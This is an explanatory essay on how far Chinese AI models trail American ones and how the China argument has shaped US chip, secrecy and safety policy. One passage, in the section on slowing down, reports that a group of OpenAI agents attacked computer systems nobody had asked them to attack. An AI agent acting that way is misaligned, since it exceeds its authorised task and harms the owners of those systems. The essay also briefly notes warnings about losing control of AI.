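*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent example, using a different index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. The length of the lag depends on which end date is used. The date of Moonshot's announcement below is from *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

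| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot unveils the model | 52 |
| 4 November | Anyone can download it | 64 |
| 3 December | It is still the best open-weight model | 93 |

The model was the same on all three dates. A lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases something better, so people can make it look small by quoting it on release day or large by quoting it later.

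The size of the gap also depends on the date from which it is counted. Raschka and Epoch choose that date by different rules, both sensible, which measure slightly different things. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January, a better one scores 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 100 in July. Raschka counts from the first day an American model reached 100, which gives a gap of six months. Epoch counts from the last day when the best American model was no better than 100, which gives one month.

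Small differences between estimated lags mean little because the scores behind them are imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ranges from 136.9 to 141.2 points once the margin of error is included. Epoch also reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that range equals almost four months of progress.

### What distorts the number

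The choice of test can change the measured lag by half a year. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had seen. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to publish, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On its own tests, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

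CAISI got its figure by giving each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and taking the model's chance of a correct answer to be 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, then converted the abilities to a points scale. DeepSeek's model got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. That gap implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

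| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing well-known public software | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public | 44% | 78% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 32% (estimated) | 71% |

Both models got nearly everything right in mathematics, so that test could not have shown even a large gap. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and giving mathematics more would have shortened the measured lag. Its findings call for caution because it is part of a government that wants America to lead, but it committed to the set of tests before seeing the results.

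Two of the largest gaps were on tests whose questions are not public. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found open-weight models about 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Public tests alone probably understate the lag, because models learn from internet text that includes many published test questions and sometimes their answers, and companies can train specifically for well-known tests. The difference doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since the private tests may also have covered harder skills.

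Unreleased models also distort the measured lag. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, but outside developers could not use it until 16 April 2025. Epoch counts from April, and counting from December would add almost four months to the lag of any Chinese model that later matched o3. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies knows which country holds back more.

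Many estimates also compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. The two comparisons usually give similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, but Americans make open-weight models too. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind by Raschka's count when it came out in 2024. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were three months behind on average, while its average for China since 2023 was seven months. Some of the difference is probably also because the average for China covers a longer period, which includes the 14 months it took to match GPT-4.

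### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a general language model called V3 in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, judged V3 about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which was built on V3.

R1 was a reasoning model: it wrote out its working at length before it answered. DeepSeek had trained it largely by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models the previous September, but it hid most of their working and said little about how it had trained them. DeepSeek showed the working, published a paper on the method and let anyone download the model.

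In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a hard American mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It did slightly worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%). DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60.

R1 became famous for a training cost of less than $6 million, but that figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model R1 was built from. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours of computing time on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in the report that this covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the 2,048 chips, which at perhaps $30,000 each would have cost more than $60 million. DeepSeek later said that turning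 V3 into R1 took a further $294,000 of training.

DeepSeek's figure was a fair estimate of the cost of one successful training run, but it did not cover the cost of building a company that could carry one out. Many people nonetheless compared it with the total AI budgets of American companies, which was misleading. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that month that one of his company's leading models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek's was cheaper, but by much less than people thought. Amodei was defending a competing product and arguing for tighter chip controls, but he was right to compare one training run with another.

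On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion. Investors feared that companies able to train models so cheaply would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. That was a guess about demand for chips rather than a measurement of who was ahead, and it soon looked wrong. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

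Later tests put R1 a few months behind. Raschka gives it a lag of 130 days, which is the time between 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and R1's release. Epoch's index gives a roughly similar result, with R1 at 139 points, between o1-mini at 137 and the full o1 at 143. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and then grew again.

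CAISI first tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that they were behind the best American models. It also found that a small OpenAI model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best model and cost about a third less, so Chinese models were not always cheaper. In the April 2026 tests, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the comparable American model on five out of seven.

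### Jensen Huang's prediction

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the Financial Times in early November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race." He cited China's cheap electricity and lighter regulation, and complained of "cynicism" in the West. Within hours Nvidia put out a softer statement in his name, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that it was vital for America to win by attracting developers around the world.

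The two statements differ on who was likely to win, but both suit a company that wants to sell chips to China. The American government had barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips there, and Huang had said the previous month that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The ban was achieving nothing if China was about to win anyway, and it was doing harm if America needed the world's developers to use its technology in order to win.

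Huang knew the industry well, and his point about electricity was sound, but he gave no date for his prediction, so nobody can say it has failed. He was more measured in December 2025, when he told an audience at a Washington think tank that America's best models were about six months ahead of China's and its chips several generations ahead. Epoch's data for that month are close to his figure for models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 152 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 145, a gap of about six months at the usual pace of progress. CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November and found it the best Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American models.

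### The estimates of 2026

The gap has looked smaller as a percentage than as a time lag. Stanford University's AI Index took its figures from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. But Arena's scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentages without changing any votes. In February 2025 the leading models had about 1,400 points, so a 1.7% lead was about 24 points, which means voters preferred the American model about 53% of the time.

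China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the next edition of the AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March 2026. That lead was slightly larger than a year earlier. The article also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, which put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in good news about Chinese technology, but the Chinese experts it interviewed said their country was still behind in advanced chips, difficult reasoning and original ideas.

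People who chat with models and vote on Arena may not notice the differences that matter most to governments. In July 2026 Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). About a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

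UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent Chinese models matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was level in cybersecurity with an American model four months older, and level overall with one six months older. Z.ai had claimed that its model was better at coding than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but on CAISI's private programming test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

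In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch's method to a newer Z.ai model and estimated a slightly longer gap for cybersecurity. This does not show that the gap had widened since July, because the two institutes used different tests.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, to December 2025 | China and the United States, average since 2023 | 7 months |
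| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |

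At the start of December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American models in general ability, and Chinese models were probably around half a year behind in cybersecurity. Nearly all recent estimates fall between three and eight months. Since R1, the gap has shown no clear trend towards either a Chinese lead or a lag of years. Some observers expected it to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months, citing American limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

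Distillation makes the lag harder to interpret. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that if Chinese companies learn partly from American models, part of their progress depends on American progress, so a three-month lag does not mean that China would take the lead three months after American companies stopped. They count smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models for research as other ways that Chinese companies draw on American technology. They do not think this makes China harmless, but they want to know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, which past scores cannot show.

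### Scoring the forecasts and the reassurances

Claims that China was far behind can also be tested. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said that China was possibly two years behind and blamed American chip controls. The next month Schmidt, who had spent years warning about China, said that America was two or three years ahead. By December, DeepSeek had matched GPT-4o, which was released that May. Schmidt then said on television that China had caught up remarkably in six months.

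| Claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2017 plan: some AI technologies and applications world-leading by 2025 | China had the best open-weight models | Met |
| Schmidt's summary of the plan: China "better than us" by 2025 | Every model at the top of Epoch's index from 2023 to 2025 was American | Wrong |
| Schmidt's own forecast, 2017: "possibly" level by late 2022 | No Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024 | Wrong, but hedged |
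| Allison and Schmidt, 2020: a narrow American lead for five years | In August 2025 GPT-5 had 150 points and the best Chinese model 145 | Right |
| Allison and Schmidt: China then catches up and quickly passes | It had not done so by December 2026 | Not so far |
| Tsai and Schmidt, 2024: China two or three years behind | Seven months, by the test of GPT-4o | Wrong |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser, June 2025: three to six months behind | Close to most later estimates | Right |

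Allison and Schmidt were also right that another breakthrough as large as deep learning would favour the United States, if large language models count as one. Kai-Fu Lee's argument that data and quick execution would favour China was less accurate. But DeepSeek's success owed a lot to clever engineering with fewer chips, which is closer to what Lee admired in Chinese companies than to what the sceptics expected.

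The warnings overstated China's progress, but the reassurances that China was two or three years behind were proved wrong sooner. The longest lag in Epoch's data was 14 months, although the data begin in January 2023 and can't rule out a two-year gap at the time of ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024, a comparison of release dates could have shown that two or three years was too long. The Tsinghua University professor Zhang Yaqin still repeated the figure in China Daily in 2026, saying that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and only two to three months behind since. His account makes DeepSeek's achievement look more sudden than it was.

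It is too early to score the National Security Commission's warning, which runs until about 2031.

### Where China leads

Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. This is some evidence against Jeffrey Ding's view that China is poor at spreading technology through its economy, at least in manufacturing. But most industrial robots repeat programmed movements, so the count is weak evidence of which country has the better AI.

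China also had about two and a half times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States at the end of 2024, and it was adding more every year. Data centres need a lot of power, so this supports Huang's claim about the future. It has not put China ahead so far, because training models also requires chips. Since 2022 the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing power and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If Chinese companies learn to make enough good chips of their own, electricity could become the scarcer resource, and China's advantage would then matter much more.

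China leads in the volume of AI research. According to the AI Index, it produced 23% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and received about 23% of the citations, while the United States produced 9% and received 13%. But 50 of that year's 100 most cited papers were American and 34 were Chinese. These numbers are a good sign of how many trained people China has.

None of these measures supports the claim that China would have the best AI by 2025, since that claim was about the technology itself. China's lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download, comes closer to supporting it. Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. In early October 2026 China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third. OpenRouter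 handles only part of the market, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, a Chinese company could win customers with a model that is three months out of date, much as Japan took the memory chip market by selling reliable products cheaply.

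## What the argument from China has done to spending, secrecy and safety rules

Since October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, American officials and companies have cited Chinese competition in arguments about almost every part of AI policy. The argument does not always succeed, so Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was exaggerating when she told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Congress has voted down one major proposal whose supporters made this argument and underfunded others, and on several questions both sides have used it.

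### Federal money and company money

The 2022 chip law funded factories immediately but left research funding to later budgets, where fear of China had much less effect. The law authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress provided $9.1 billion. In 2025 the Trump administration, which described itself as racing China, proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, and Congress refused. Early that year the administration also tried to dismiss federal employees still on probation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that these included most of the federal employees working on AI.

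In 2024, a congressional commission asked for a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The nearest thing to it so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order mentions the Manhattan Project and "a race for global technology dominance", but the mission aims to use AI in scientific research, and an executive order cannot provide new money.

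Military contractors also used the argument, though the dates do not always support a link between it and their contracts. In July 2023, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, but Scale had won its $249 million Pentagon agreement the year before. Palantir, whose contracts in this period were worth up to $10 billion by Transformer's count, had already been selling software to the armed forces for more than a decade.

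Private investment is far larger than all of this. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years, and OpenAI said it would secure American leadership in AI. Journalists had reported an earlier version of the plan in March 2024, and builders were already at work on the first site in Texas when it was announced. The companies also had much closer rivals in the United States than in China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that small gap is enough reason to build quickly.

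The argument from China was more useful for getting things only governments can give, such as faster permits. It has not persuaded the towns where data centres are built. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) describes politicians of both parties distancing themselves from the projects while many communities try to block them. Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, has blamed a coordinated Chinese propaganda campaign for turning Americans against data centres, but higher electricity bills and lost farmland are simpler explanations.

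### Chip controls and their reversals

The export rule of 7 October 2022 is the clearest case of a policy adopted because of China. Officials named China throughout the text and said they wanted to keep advanced chips from its military and surveillance agencies.

US officials had been working towards broader export controls for some time. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in March 2021, and the government had already restricted sales to particular Chinese companies and supercomputer centres. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a shift in official thinking in 2021 and 2022, from preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI to preventing China from getting it first. This shift came before ChatGPT was released and before any Chinese model had caused alarm.

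Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the controls, had rejected the claim that China's data gave it a decisive advantage. This was consistent with supporting the controls, because they depended on the belief that America was ahead and could stay ahead by withholding something China could not make. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said America should keep "as large of a lead as possible".

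The rules have changed many times since.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send China the best AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | The limits now cover the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| January 2025 | Biden's officials extend chip licensing to most of the world |
| April 2025 | Trump's officials require a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China |
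| May 2025 | They cancel the January rule two days before companies have to comply |
| July and August 2025 | They allow the H20 again, and Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of its sales |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the much faster H200, for a 25% share |

Supporters of the later decisions also said they wanted to beat China. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and preferred Chinese AI on American chips to Chinese AI on Chinese chips. This position is coherent if AGI is far off, because market share then matters more than who has the most computing power next year. But taking a share of the revenue does not make a chip safer to sell. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to commercial pressure, as American technology companies looked abroad for growth. Sacks's plan also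 depended on Chinese companies using American chips, and Chinese officials soon told them to avoid the H20.

In December 2025, days before Trump allowed sales of the H200 chip to China, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Chhabra (2025) also criticised the Biden administration for moving too slowly. That criticism deserves some weight because he had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, which made it awkward for him to say. But Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it gains commercially if they are short of chips.

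It is hard to tell whether the chip controls have worked. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek, who was in a position to know, as saying that his company's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. According to Phenomenal World, the limits are at least as likely to have pushed Chinese companies to innovate as to have held them back. They could have done both to the same company, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them well. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which the controls did not block in their first year, so that year was not much of a test.

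### Model weights and foreign users

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The January 2025 rule included the first American export control on weights. The control covered only the most powerful closed models and exempted any whose weights were already published. It ended in May with the rest of the rule.

By mid-2025, competition with China had become an argument for publishing model weights. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 had spread around the world, and in July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models so that other countries would build on them. Worry about China can therefore lead people to want American weights kept secret, if they are concerned about what Chinese engineers could learn from them, or published, if they are concerned about whose models everyone else will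 use.

Companies also imposed their own limits on access. OpenAI cut off developers in China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in China or another restricted country from using its services, wherever those companies were based. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier company had gone so far.

The most drastic limit came on 12 June 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the order included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. The company called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*.

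There is little basis for blaming this order on fear of China. It applied to Canadians as much as to Chinese citizens, and the government gave no specific details of its concern (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access*, 2026). *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raised punishment as another possible motive, since the White House had already made several moves against the company. Officials may have had China in mind, but nothing they published shows it. Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model to the public by 1 September, so the government had evidently relented in some way.

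### Accusations of copying

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. DeepSeek later replied that it had trained V3 on ordinary web pages, some of which may have contained text from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

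Anthropic's access to its own records made it a good source on whether the accounts existed, but a weaker one on how much the Chinese models had improved as a result, which matters more for judging China's position. It also presented the accusation as support for chip controls, which it already wanted.

Companies would have kept some secrets even if no one had warned about China. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model four months before DeepSeek released R1, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding it protected OpenAI from Google and Anthropic as well as from DeepSeek. Secrecy has also grown in China, where officials have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

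### California's safety bill

The argument that safety rules help China is older than ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting uses of AI such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". Chinese companies were very good at facial recognition, but that did not settle whether Americans wanted the technology used more widely.

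In 2024 opponents used the argument from China against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he objected that the bill singled out the largest models and ignored how people used them, and he did not mention China. OpenAI, Meta and several members of Congress from California had also opposed the bill, often because they thought it would hurt the state's industry. That argument was probably more persuasive to a governor of California than the one about China.

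A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The American Edge Project had spent that year warning in ads that state laws would let China surge ahead.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, estimates the cost of safety testing. Based on the budgets of two non-profit testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, it allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work. Training a model such as GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time and delay would raise this to about 1%. If a 1% increase in cost meant a 1% delay, a model that took a year to build would be about four days late, while America's lead is at least three months.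 The estimate covers only modest rules. A law that made companies wait for a regulator's approval could delay them far longer.

### Repeal, the Action Plan and state laws

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

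R1 can't have caused the repeal, because Trump had promised it during his campaign. The Republican platform of July 2024 also included it, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. It also seems unlikely that reporting test results had hampered anyone, since the order did not require a licence to build or release a model.

The Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opened by saying that the United States was racing for "global dominance" in AI. It called for removing regulatory barriers and discouraged state laws. But it also called for the government to study how models work inside and to test them for national security risks. CAISI, which does much of this testing, was Biden's AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration dropped "Safety" from its name and assigned it to assess foreign rivals' models. Concern about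 China thus helped to preserve a government testing laboratory.

Senator Ted Cruz led the attempt to stop states from regulating AI. When he announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said America would not beat China if it chose to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as an example of what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies use national security to resist oversight. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax bill. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Cruz's argument about China had not persuaded Republican governors who objected to losing their powers, or Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and musicians.

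Trump tried again that November, writing that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Congress still did not act, so in December he signed an order that refers to a race with "adversaries" and tells the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The order can pressure states but cannot repeal their laws, and SB 53 took effect in January.

### Is China racing?

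In his 2025 essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that people were justifying weak safety rules with a false story that China was racing to superintelligence and, through it, to lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage noting that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win it. The companies racing to AGI are mostly American ones racing each other.

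His evidence about the Chinese government is fairly strong. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to get AI into industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore "development paths" for it. The startup Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion from private funding and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

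The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, which fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument less well. Chinese companies also trail American ones by only three to eight months, so China will soon have any dangerous ability that American models acquire, whatever its government planned. His argument is a good answer to people who say that Beijing is pouring its resources into a secret AGI project, but a weaker one to those who simply want better security around American models.

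He also feared that telling the story would make it true. There is a little evidence for this from China, the country whose reaction matters, though it is only one remark at one meeting. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant complained that its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". Part of his argument is that a country well ahead of its rivals can "cash in" some of its lead and spend the time making its systems safe, while a country level with them cannot. He also called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power, and soon afterwards started a hedge fund that invests in those industries.

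Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if China does not attack first and if Washington would slow down once it was ahead. They doubt that Washington would, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. This doubt is serious, because a lead improves safety only if the country that holds it uses it to slow down.

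Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two of the people most associated with warnings about China, have worried about this too. In 2025, only weeks after Wang told Trump to win "the AI War", they and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned in a strategy paper that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind.

### The argument over slowing down

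Despite its talk of a race, the Trump administration issued an executive order in June 2026 asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists naivety about China among the immediate criticisms of the request.

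Amodei went further on 12 September. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with China. He argued that companies could do this without giving up America's lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of new AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

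Trump answered the next day that America was ahead of China, adding, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) adds that Trump and his allies thought the warnings were overblown or self-serving. The argument from China was plainly one reason for the refusal, but an administration that disliked regulation might well have refused without it.

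Some safety measures went ahead despite the argument from China. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews of the companies' technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). During a visit by Xi Jinping that month, the US and Chinese governments also took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Members of Congress had proposed several bills to regulate frontier models, but none was law by early December.

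On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is about an eighth of a one-year lead, but nearly half of the three-month lead that the best Chinese model's recent scores suggest.

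Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wants a law with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself, together with continued chip controls. He argues that the controls hold China back and so give American companies time to be careful. Anthropic makes a similar case in its policy paper, urging democracies not to waste their lead in computing power.

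The forecasters at the AI Futures Project draw a different conclusion from the same rivalry. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. America's lead is much shorter than that, so slowing down for that long would require an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious. If China then refused a deal and kept racing, Lifland thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

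The AI Futures Project has also argued, in *How to pace the US frontier*, that American rules would slow China down too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This argument counters the usual objection that such rules would help China catch up, and it is strongest if the accusations of copying are true.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai accepts that any pause would need American and Chinese laboratories to stop under the same conditions, with some way to check that they had. But it treats Anthropic's proposal as part of a longer effort to strengthen the company's position in defence, cybersecurity and public policy. American critics of talk of an AI race have said much the same about the companies that warn about China.
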